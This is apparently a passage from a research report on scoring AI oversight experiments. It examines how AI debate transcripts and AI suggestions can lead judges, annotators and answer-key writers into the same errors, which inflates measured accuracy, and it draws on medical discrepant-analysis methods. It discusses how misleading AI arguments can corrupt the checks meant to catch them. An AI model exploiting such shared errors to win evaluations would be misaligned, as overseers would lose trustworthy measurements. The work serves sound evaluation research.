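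An analysis of voting provides more useful data on shared errors. Carro and colleagues combined participants from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Participants gave these answers before any discussion with each other, so discussion could not have made their errors coincide.

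Individual accuracy after the debate was about 59% across the three experiments. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 63% by majority vote, while three judges who were always right or wrong together would stay at 59%. The observed majority-vote accuracy of 62.5% is close to the prediction for independent judges, but with only 72 groups its standard error is about 6 points, so it is consistent with both predictions.

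The individual answers, which the researchers say are public, would allow a better test. For each group, one could count how often two members were both wrong before reading the debate and again afterwards. The same people answer the same question both times, blind at first, so an increase in $c$ would suggest the transcript caused it. However, with 72 groups the standard error of each estimate would be about 0.016, and that of the change could be over 0.02, so an increase of 0.03 could easily go undetected.

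The paper also reports a correlation of at most 0.04 between the correctness of single AI judges' verdicts "on the same topic". Each topic has ten subtopics with their own debates, so this figure probably combines verdicts on different transcripts. It doesn't show that readers of a single transcript make independent errors.

Both studies had answer keys that existed before the debates. Their data could therefore show whether judges made the same errors as each other, but not whether judges would share errors with experts who wrote the key after reading the same transcript.

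### The effective number of raters

Many studies outside debate express shared errors as a correlation $r$ instead of a covariance. The correlation adjusts for how often each rater is right. For two raters with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)}}.$$

In the running example, with accuracies of 90% and 80% and $c$ = 0.03, the correlation is 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25.

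This correlation determines how much information a group of raters provides. Score each of $n$ raters 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $v$ be the variance of one rater's score. If every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of the group's average score is

$$\frac{v}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

The average of $k$ independent raters would have variance $v/k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $k$ gives the *effective number* of raters:

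$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The result is $n$ when errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they always coincide. It approaches $1/r$ as the group grows, so a group whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 is never equivalent to more than four independent raters.

The formula also shows why the effect of speaking order in the detective study is uncertain. The differences between stories correspond to a correlation of about 0.1 among people judging the same story. When stories are compared, the roughly 92 judges of each story therefore count as only about nine independent judges. All 369 judges count as about 36, too few to establish a 22-point difference.

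The effective number describes the precision of an average, and it can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. In the earlier example, 101 judges read one shared transcript, each was right 80% of the time, and the correlation was 0.25. The formula gives an effective number of 3.9 independent judges, but the majority of the 101 was right 80% of the time, while a majority of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be right 90% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives the same warning about its own figures.

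### Correlated errors without a shared argument

Raters' judgments can be highly correlated even when nobody has given them an argument. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which performs better. Each practitioner had at least two years' experience running such tests, and the study excluded anyone who had studied the library the tests came from. They saw 50 pairs of pages, with no AI analysis.

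The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 pairs right. Yet they agreed far more often than chance. The correlation between their votes was 0.54, which makes 15 votes equivalent to those of about 1.8 independent experts (15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 1.75).

The 0.54 is a correlation between votes, not errors. The distinction often matters because accurate raters agree by following the truth, but these practitioners' votes had almost no relation to the right answers. Nearly all of their agreement must therefore be conditional dependence, with a $c$ of about 0.13. Two practitioners would both be wrong on about 40% of pairs, compared with 27% if their errors were independent. Dooskin attributes this to shared conventional wisdom about what makes a good web page. The study comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of these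 tests, and it labels the result exploratory.

AI judges also tend to err on the same items. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

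Item difficulty explains some of this, but apparently not most of it. Grouping items into three levels of difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. But these levels were based on how much people disagreed about each item, so they would miss items that are easy for people but hard for language models. Asking each model to write out its reasoning before answering raised the correlation to 0.46, even though no model read another's reasoning.

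| Raters | What they all saw | Number | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners, Dooskin | Two web pages | 15 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| AI judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Two AI responses | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier AI judges, same study | Two AI responses | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

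The last two rows are less clear-cut, because the judges were comparing AI-written responses, any of which could have contained a misleading argument. They still show that more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. The three frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91% to 93% of the time but made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

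A judge and an answer key might also share errors in this way. Dooskin tested an AI model's predictions against a commercial library of A/B tests and found that 44% of the library's listed winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. The model agreed slightly better with the full set of labels than with the reliable ones (0.141 against 0.108, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Dooskin attributes this to assumptions about good design shared by the model and the people who chose the labels. If so, their errors coincided without either side reading the other's arguments. But the difference could easily be due to chance.

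### Why a blind comparison group is needed

Since these panels made the same mistakes without a shared argument, a high correlation among readers of one transcript would not prove that the transcript caused it. Its contribution is the difference between exposed and blind groups:

$$c_{\text{exposed}} - c_{\text{blind}}.$$

If exposed readers had a covariance of 0.03 and blind readers had 0.025, the transcripts would have added only 0.005. Randomly assigning readers to the two groups would make other explanations for the difference unlikely.

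The difference could also be negative. If most people share a misconception that a good debate corrects, blind participants would be wrong together more often than exposed ones. Experimenters should therefore report each group's accuracy and how often two members are both wrong, as well as $c$. The possible range of $c$ depends on accuracy, so a change in accuracy can change $c$ even if people are just as likely to make the same mistakes.

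The blind group also needs some basis for answering. People who knew nothing about the stolen necklace would have to guess, and we would learn little from their errors. A better comparison for the detective study would be people who read the original story. For specialists, it would be people who answer from their own knowledge and the usual reference materials, without seeing the AI's arguments.

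Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If the blind group had as many questions and participants as the manipulated debates of Liu and colleagues, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.015, so an increase of 0.03 would be barely detectable.

### Does expertise protect readers?

An expert who writes the key should be harder to mislead than an ordinary judge, but there is little direct evidence on this. Liu and colleagues asked participants about their experience of judging debates, taking part in debates and solving mysteries, and their familiarity with the bias used in the debate they had read. None of these improved accuracy or consistently protected people from the manipulation. People who were very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who were not (42% against 58%), but the difference was barely significant and was one of several comparisons.

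Those participants rated their own experience, and someone who knows many mysteries doesn't thereby know who stole a particular necklace. A chemist checking a claim about a reaction may already know the answer or be able to test it. The results suggest that general experience with arguments is not enough, but they provide little evidence about the effect of knowing the subject.

The study of prior beliefs comes a little closer. Carro and colleagues asked participants for their general view of each topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, before asking the specific question. Among people who had the right general view and started with the right specific answer, 2 of 29 abandoned that answer after a debate and 11 of 29 did so after consultancy. People who started with the right specific answer but had the wrong general view abandoned it more often, 2 of 9 after a debate and 7 of 12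 after consultancy.

Background knowledge may therefore offer some protection, and an opposing debater may offer more. But the numbers are very small, and these participants were members of the public who happened to be right about a topic. Confidence was also more informative in this study than in the detective study. Among people who had read a debate in the main or group conditions, 74% of those with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% overall. The studies may differ because the researchers designed and screened the detective debates to mislead.

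Expertise can also create shared errors. The practitioners in Dooskin's study had learned similar ideas about web design, which led them to the same wrong answers. They were no more accurate when they were highly confident. An AI argument that appealed to those shared ideas might persuade all of them.

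## Answer keys written or revised after reading the AI's arguments

In the debate experiments described so far, the AI's arguments came too late to affect the answer key. Elsewhere in AI evaluation, the people who write the key often read AI text first. They may choose from labels that an AI suggests, read its commentary before settling a disagreement between experts, or correct a finished key after an AI gives a different answer. If the text shifts the key towards the AI's answers, it raises the score of the AI and of any judge who believed it. Most of the studies below score the AI that supplied the text, not a judge who read it.

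### Annotators who see an AI's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared blind and exposed annotators. The 410 participants were crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online tasks. In the main experiment, participants read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, appeared in each excerpt. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme went into the answer key if at least three marked it.

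The blind group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, shown as a line of text below the excerpt, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggestions that the annotators also marked, and the ranges cover these three formats.

| Annotators who had to mark the theme | Blind | Exposed |
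|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% in the last row is how often all five annotators marked a theme that GPT-4 had picked when they saw it highlighted. Five blind annotators rarely all marked such a theme. A researcher who knew only the 38% figure might take it as strong evidence that GPT-4 was right.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against both keys. They used the *F1 score*, which combines two measures. *Precision*, $P$, is the share of the AI's labels that appear in the key, and *recall*, $R$, is the share of the key's labels that the AI found:

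$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose an AI marks a theme in 40 excerpts, the key marks it in 30, and 20 excerpts are marked in both. Precision is 50%, recall is 67% and F1 is 0.57. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count the many excerpts that neither the AI nor the key marks with the theme.

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the blind key and 0.79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. For one theme, health education by community organisations, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4 had labelled each excerpt only once, so the entire increase came from the change in the key. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its suggestions.

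An exposed key may also raise the scores of AI systems that had no part in writing it. Llama scored 0.44 against the blind annotators but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, because the two models tended to pick the same themes. If the key had shifted towards GPT-4's labels, Llama's score would probably have risen too. The same could happen in a debate experiment if the judge and the debaters are similar models.

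None of this shows that the exposed key was worse. The annotators who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better, and they failed the attention checks no more often than the blind group. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for the blind group, but they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The two keys give different pictures of the conversations, though. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared 4 times in the blind key and 19 times in the exposed one, and no outside fact can show which count is better.

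These were untrained people interpreting ambiguous remarks, a task where suggestions probably have the most influence. Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists, or people who know the communities involved, might resist them more.

People also accept wrong suggestions when a question has a definite answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Those with a favourable view of automation missed more errors than sceptics did, and bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many errors people would have made without them.

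Beck and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for treating agreement among annotators as evidence of good labels when the annotators had seen the same suggestions. They cite research which found that errors are more systematic and less random when people correct a machine's labels than when they work without such labels.

### A key from an adjudicator who read the AI's commentary

A study of teaching videos is closer to the case of experts writing an answer key. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos and explains its scores. They recruited 12 experts, all with a degree and teaching experience, to rate 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The experts scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and whether the vocabulary suited the intended pupils. They first rated all the videos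 without seeing the AI's output. Then they saw its scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

In Dong and colleagues' study, one researcher acted as adjudicator and set the answer key after reading the blind ratings, the experts' discussion and the AI's commentary. The team also calculated a blind consensus, the average of the experts' first-round scores without the highest and lowest. Their main measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a rater's score and the score in the key. The AI system ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, they ran it on a GPT model, whose commentary the adjudicator had not read.

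| Version of the AI | Did the adjudicator read its commentary? | Error against the adjudicator's key | Error against the blind consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT | No | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The GPT and Gemini versions are about equally accurate when scored against the blind consensus, and both are level with the median expert, whose error was 0.87. When they are scored against the adjudicator's key, the Gemini version's error is little more than half the GPT version's. The comparison between the versions therefore depends on which key is used. Dong and colleagues recognise this problem and mainly use the blind consensus to compare their AI with people.

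The adjudicator's key differed from the Gemini version's scores on 47% of items, and by two points or more on 8%, so the adjudicator did not simply copy the AI. Averaging may also explain some of the gap between 0.55 and 0.85. An average of ten people's scores rarely reaches 1 or 5, so an AI that uses the whole scale, as the Gemini version did, will tend to look less accurate against an average than against one person's judgements. Averaging would not explain why the GPT version's error went up, unless its scores were much less spread out.

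The commentary also brought the experts closer to each other. Dong and colleagues measured this with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two experts' scores for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two scores picked at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It rose from 0.38 in the blind round to 0.50 after the experts saw the commentary (95% confidence interval for the increase, 0.06 to 0.17), but was still below 0.667, a conventional minimum for reliable ratings.

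Alpha doesn't depend on the answer key, so Dong and colleagues present the increase in alpha as independent evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently. But all 12 experts read the same commentary, and they would also have become more consistent if the commentary had led them to the same mistakes. Practice could explain some of the increase too, since no group rated the videos twice without AI help.

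Whether the experts became more accurate is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the key. Dong and colleagues repeated the calculation with five keys, using the 86 items on which the experts had seen the AI's real scores:

| Key | Exposed to the AI? | Experts' error when blind | Experts' error after the commentary | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator's key | Yes | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
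| Mean of blind scores, rounded | No | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Mean without highest and lowest | No | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Median of blind scores | No | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Most common blind score | No | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The experts improved on every key, so the adjudicator's exposure can't be the only reason they improved. It does seem to have made the improvement look larger, since the improvement is only about a third to seven-tenths as large on the blind keys. But the blind keys are also biased. They consist of the experts' first-round scores, which makes the first-round errors look smaller and leaves less room for improvement. The true improvement could lie between the figures from the blind keys and the adjudicator's key.

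### When the AI is right and the experts are wrong

The AI may instead have scored better against the adjudicator's key because its commentary identified real faults that the experts missed. In that case, reading the commentary made the key more accurate.

In at least one case, the AI caught an error that all 12 experts had missed in the blind round. The narrator of a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, says that DNA replicates during prophase I, but it replicates before the division begins. The experts had all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. A key based on the blind ratings would count the AI's correct objection as an error.

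Dong and colleagues found 16 items on which the adjudicator's key differed from the average blind score by at least 0.8 points in the direction of the AI's judgement. They treat this as the maximum number of cases in which the AI identified something the experts had missed, because some may be ordinary differences of opinion. The count also relies on the adjudicator, who might have been persuaded by a bad argument. The meiosis case is more convincing because anyone can settle it with a biology textbook.

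An answer key written or revised after reading the AI's arguments can contain fewer errors than one written without them and still be a worse basis for scoring the AI. Good commentary from the AI helps experts remove errors that the AI would not have made. The errors that remain, or that bad commentary adds, are more likely to be ones the AI shares, and when it does, its wrong answers are scored as correct.

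Dong and colleagues planted errors to test how often experts would accept bad commentary. They changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points before showing them to the experts. The experts had been told that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its output. After screening, 26 planted errors remained, 17 too harsh and 9 too generous.

The experts were fairly good at noticing the planted errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 2.73 with the planted errors and 3.85 with scores the AI had got right. A randomly chosen planted error had a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score 77% of the time. The experts clearly rejected 44% of the planted errors, giving them a rating of 1 or 2, and rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught large errors more easily, rejecting 55% of those four points off but only 29% of those two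 points off.

Experts who failed to reject an error usually did not adopt it. They changed 21% of their 312 ratings on these items, and 17% of those changes, or about 11 ratings, moved towards the planted score.

These results are encouraging, but the screening limits what we can conclude from them. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could check by watching the video, without outside knowledge of the subject. Catching the narrator's mistake about meiosis did require outside knowledge, and none of the experts caught it. If the AI had made a similar mistake in its commentary, they might well have missed that too. An adjudicator who knew no more biology than the experts would have been just as likely to miss it.

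### Correcting a key after the AI disagrees

An AI can also influence an answer key that experts finished without its help. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, who supplied the answers. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 of the 50 correctly with internet access.

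Astra's score was lower at first because it appeared to have made mistakes on several other problems. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case, and each correction added two percentage points to its score.

There is good reason to trust these corrections, because the answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess, such as the result of solving a set of differential equations by computer. Two calculations are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by chance, and the specialists could check their own work for the mistake. A key that could not be revised would have marked several correct answers as wrong. Such errors in the keys will become more common as AI systems overtake the people who write them, and experimenters will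 need some way to learn from an AI's objections.

The researchers made a second change after the final runs. An automated check of the answers showed that two questions had left some conventions open, so the key now accepts the conventions used in the systems' answers. This seems fair, since the fault was in the questions. But like the first change, it could only change answers from wrong to right.

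AI may also have influenced some of the original solutions, because some specialists used AI tools to work them out. If a specialist's AI tool and Astra made the same mistake, the two answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them.

Other projects deliberately use an AI's disagreement with the answer key to find errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes correcting labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers proposed the label that a model rated most likely and changed the key if at least three of five crowdworkers agreed on it. The model therefore supplied both the proposed answer and the reason to check the old one.

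*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a similar method on a test of whether AI can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Checking all 4,917 items by hand would have been expensive, and most were uncontroversial, so a panel of models ranked them by how strongly the models' predictions contradicted the answer key, and people reviewed only the most suspicious ones. The reviewers made the final decisions, with two of three required to agree, but the models had highlighted possible answers for them.

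### Why rechecking only disagreements raises the score

Medical researchers have used the same procedure for decades under the name *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. They compare a new test with an existing one that is known to be imperfect. When the two disagree, they use a third test to decide which was right and correct the existing test's result if necessary. When the two agree, they accept the result without further testing.

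The FDA, the US medical device regulator, advised against this in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests. Its example has 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease, and a third test that is always right, so any problem must come from the procedure itself.

| New test | Existing test | Patients | New test counted as right at first | Counted as right after rechecking | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
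| Positive | Positive | 40 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 171 | 171 | 165 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **211 (95.9%)** | **219 (99.5%)** | **212 (96.4%)** |

The new test is right for 96.4% of patients. Rechecking the nine disagreements raises its score from 95.9%, which is slightly too low, to 99.5%, which is much too high. The corrected score counts 219 results as correct, but only 212 are. The other seven come from patients for whom both tests were wrong. Because the tests agreed on these patients, their results are not rechecked and count as correct.

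The score can't fall, because rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If $A$ is the original rate of agreement and the third test sides with the new test in a share $s$ of disagreements, the score after rechecking is

$$A + s(1-A),$$

which is at least $A$ whatever the value of $s$. The FDA points out that even tossing a coin to settle the disagreements would improve the score. In this example, a coin would raise it to about 98% on average.

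Errors shared by a judge and an expert make the problem worse, because rechecking their disagreements cannot catch the claims on which a transcript misled them both. If rater 1 from the running example is the judge and rater 2 wrote the key, the judge is right on 90% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of claims, and the judge would score 92% even after a perfect recheck of every disagreement. If they have read the same transcripts, both are wrong on 5%, and the judge scores 95% after the same recheck.

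The format of the questions also affects how easily mistakes are noticed. In *TheoPhysEval*, two people who made different mistakes would almost always get different numbers, and the mismatch would reveal an error. Most debate experiments offer only two answers, so a judge and an expert who are both wrong always agree. Shared errors are still possible in the physics problems because many adapt a published calculation, and a mistake in the original paper could mislead both the specialist and the AI.

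The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only its disagreements with another test, even when a perfect third test resolves them. The results can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, likewise reports that experts typically don't recommend the method because its estimates are biased.

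The method is still used. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested the samples on which they disagreed, and took the majority result of the three tests as the new standard for scoring both. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) handled disagreements more carefully. It investigated them with additional tests and reported the results, but did not use them to recalculate the panel's accuracy.

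The FDA also warns against incorporation bias. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in a study that compared commercial AI software with specialists reading X-rays of dogs and cats. The study treated the majority opinion as correct, but counted the AI's opinion along with the radiologists'. On average, fewer than six radiologists had read each case, so the AI's vote could sometimes have decided whether its own answer was counted as right.

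To correct a key without this bias, researchers also have to check some of the answers on which the AI and the key agree. The FDA considers this essential for an unbiased estimate, along with a third test accurate enough to serve as a reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe several modified versions of discrepant analysis that take this approach, though they say more research is needed to establish how much of the bias it removes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* suggests extending its own method in similar ways, by reviewing a random sample of items that the models did not flag and by having people review items again without the highlighted answers.

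The sample has to be large enough to find errors that may be rare. In the FDA's example, 7 of the 211 agreements were shared errors. A random check of 50 agreements would miss all seven about 15% of the time, and a check of 100 about 1% of the time. The reviewers would also need not to have seen the AI's arguments.

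## How shared errors distort a judge's measured accuracy

If the answer key is wrong about a question, a judge who answers correctly loses credit and a judge who makes the same mistake gains it. Errors in the key can therefore raise or lower a judge's score, depending on how often the judge repeats them.

### The formula for apparent accuracy

Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy, $k$ the accuracy of the key, and $c$ the error covariance between them. On a question with two options, the judge agrees with the key if both are right or both are wrong. By the definition of $c$, both are right on a share $ak + c$ of questions and both are wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-k) + c$. Apparent accuracy, $A$, is the sum:

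$$A = ak + (1-a)(1-k) + 2c.$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the error in the score:

$$A - a = 2c - (1-k)(2a-1).$$

If the judge's errors are independent of the key's, $c$ is zero and the score understates the accuracy of any judge who does better than chance. Such a judge is right on most of the questions that the key gets wrong, and so loses more credit on those questions than they gain. For example, a judge who is right 75% of the time scores 70% against a key that is right 90% of the time.

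Shared errors work in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel when

$$c = \frac{(1-k)(2a-1)}{2},$$

and above this break-even point the score is too high. At break-even, the judge repeats exactly half of the key's mistakes. For the judge and key above, $c$ is then 0.025, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.19. All four panels of raters compared earlier had correlations above that, although the members of those panels probably had more in common than a judge and a specialist would.

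The same judge and key can produce very different scores:

| Error covariance $c$ | Correlation | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.025 (lowest possible) | −0.19 | 65% |
| 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.025 (break-even) | 0.19 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 0.075 (highest possible) | 0.58 | 85% |

In these formulas, $c$ covers all the questions together, so a shared tendency to say "true" also raises the score. With more than two options, a judge and a key that are both wrong may still give different answers, so they match by chance less often. But an argument for one particular wrong answer would lead both to it.

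The formula also helps interpret the 84% agreement in the debates of Michael and colleagues. If the key is right 92.5% of the time, the judges' true accuracy would be about 90% only if their errors were independent of the key's. If $c$ were about 0.026, a correlation of 0.26, their true accuracy would be 84%, the same as the reported agreement. Any such correlation could not have come from the transcripts, because the key was blind to them.

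### A worked example

Suppose one transcript in five is misleading. Judges are right 90% of the time after reading a sound transcript and 15% after a misleading one. The experts who write the key read the same transcripts but also have their own knowledge, so they are right 95% and 70% of the time. Overall, the judges are right on 75% of questions and the experts on 90%, as before. The formula for two kinds of transcript gives $c$ = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.03, just above break-even. The expected counts for one judge, one expert and 1,000 questions are:

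| Transcripts | Questions | Judge right | Expert right | Both right | Both wrong | Judge agrees with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 720 | 760 | 684 | 4 | 688 |
| Misleading | 200 | 30 | 140 | 21 | 51 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 900 | 705 | 55 | 760 |

The key is wrong on 100 questions. The judge is right on 45 of these and loses credit for them, but repeats the key's mistake on the other 55 and gains credit. The score is therefore 76%, one point above the judge's true accuracy.

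A one-point error looks harmless, but it is the sum of two larger ones. The key's mistakes would lower the score by 5 points if they were independent of the judge's, and the shared errors raise it by 6. Correcting only one of these makes the score worse. Suppose the experimenters learn that the key is right 90% of the time and adjust for this, assuming independent errors. Solving the formula for $a$ with $c$ = 0 gives

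$$a = \frac{A + k - 1}{2k - 1} = \frac{0.66}{0.80} = 82.5\%,$$

which is 7.5 points too high. Rechecking every disagreement with a perfect source would also give too high a figure, 80.5%, because the 55 shared errors would still count as correct.

Medical statisticians have faced the same problem. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several corrections for errors in a reference, and all of them performed poorly in the scenarios where the test and the reference had dependent errors. This is expected, because the methods assume the errors are independent.

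When errors are independent, a rough correction can be better than none. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, calculated the bias of several methods for a fairly rare disease and a reference test that misses 40% of cases. Rechecking disagreements with a third test usually came closest to the truth, even though that test was no better than the reference. This supports a method that most statisticians advise against, but only in a particular setting where the tests do not share errors.

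### Comparing judges and protocols

Experimenters often care less about the exact score than about which judge or protocol does better. Shared errors can distort these comparisons even when each score is nearly right.

Suppose judges are right 75% of the time under both debate and consultancy, and experts write a key after reading the debates. The experimenters then use the same key to score the consultancies, whose arguments mislead people on an unrelated set of questions. The debate judges score 76% because they share errors with the key, while the consultancy judges, who don't, score 70%. With 1,000 verdicts under each protocol, the six-point difference would be about three standard errors, which would look like strong evidence that judges are more accurate under debate, and collecting more verdicts would make that false conclusion seem more certain.

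The consultancy judges would have to be right 82.5% of the time to match the debate judges' score. Debate judges could therefore be several percentage points less accurate than consultancy judges and still score higher.

Comparisons between two medical tests can go wrong in a similar way. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, show that an imperfect reference can bias the comparison, and that changing the reference between studies adds a further problem. They suggest that it may be better to use only studies that compare the tests directly if the references are not described in enough detail. In an oversight experiment, comparing two protocols directly against one key keeps $k$ the same for both, but not $c$ if the experts have read only one protocol's transcripts.

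Shared errors can also change the ranking of judges within one protocol. Suppose a judge more sceptical than the one in the worked example is right 85% of the time after a sound transcript and 50% after a misleading one. The sceptic is right on 78% of questions, compared with the other judge's 75%. But the sceptic's errors overlap less with the key's ($c$ = 0.014), so the sceptic scores 75.2% against the key, slightly below the other judge's 76%. Experimenters who used this key to select or train judges would favour the one who is easier to mislead.

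### Sensitivity and specificity

A single covariance is enough to find the error in overall accuracy, but sensitivity and specificity can have errors of their own. Subtil and colleagues give formulas for medical tests that apply equally to judges. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true, and let the subscripts $J$ and $K$ stand for the judge and the key. The error in the judge's apparent sensitivity is

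$$\frac{\pi c_{\text{true}} + (1-\pi)c_{\text{false}} - (1-\pi)(1-Sp_K)(Se_J+Sp_J-1)}{P(\text{key says true})}.$$

The covariances again raise measured sensitivity, and the key's mistakes lower it. For specificity, the last term of the numerator becomes $\pi(1-Se_K)(Se_J+Sp_J-1)$ and the denominator becomes the probability that the key says false. If true and false claims are equally common, and the judge and the key are each as accurate on true claims as on false ones, these formulas give the same break-even point as before.

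When one answer is rarer than the other, measured sensitivity and specificity can be wrong in opposite directions. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, found that positively dependent errors can make a test look better or worse than it is, although they are commonly believed to make it look better. The direction depends on how common the disease is, how accurate the test is, and how strongly its errors coincide with the reference's among people with and without the disease. In one case, where the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and their errors are moderately dependent, the measured sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of specificity.

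The formulas show the size of this effect. The following table uses the same 80% figures for a judge and a key, with a covariance of 0.06 among both true and false claims:

| Share of claims that are true | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 86% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 62% | 80% |

Measured overall accuracy is exactly right in every row, because 0.06 happens to be the break-even covariance for this judge and key, but measured sensitivity and specificity are wrong by up to 18 points. These errors matter most in experiments where the judge looks for something rare, such as an occasional dangerous answer. Consultancy experiments mostly avoid the problem by having half the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

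The dental review by Alkhattab and Bokhary includes a case in which the reference may have greatly affected measured accuracy. Two studies evaluated the same family of commercial AI software for detecting inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. One compared the software with an expert and a trainee who read the same 20 X-rays, covering 60 teeth, and found a sensitivity of 92.3%. The other used 334 X-rays covering 339 teeth, and its reference was three-dimensional scans read by two specialists who had not seen the software's results. The software's sensitivity against those scans was 47.9%, while clinicians reading the X-rays reached 65.3%.

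The first study could not count lesions that the X-rays did not show, which probably explains part of the gap. But the studies also differed in their patients, design and testing conditions, and 60 teeth is a small sample, so shared errors are not the only possible cause.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate how large the effect of a shared image could be. They suppose that a reader detects 27% of the lesions, the rate for a single digital X-ray in the study of human cadavers, and that the software copies the reader's judgements with occasional mistakes. Software with a reported sensitivity of 90% would then find only about 26% of the lesions. This is not an estimate for any real product, since software might also detect lesions that a human reader would miss.

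### Fitting a latent class model to the same example

Experimenters who distrust the key might treat the expert as just another rater and fit the ordinary latent class model, which assumes conditional independence.

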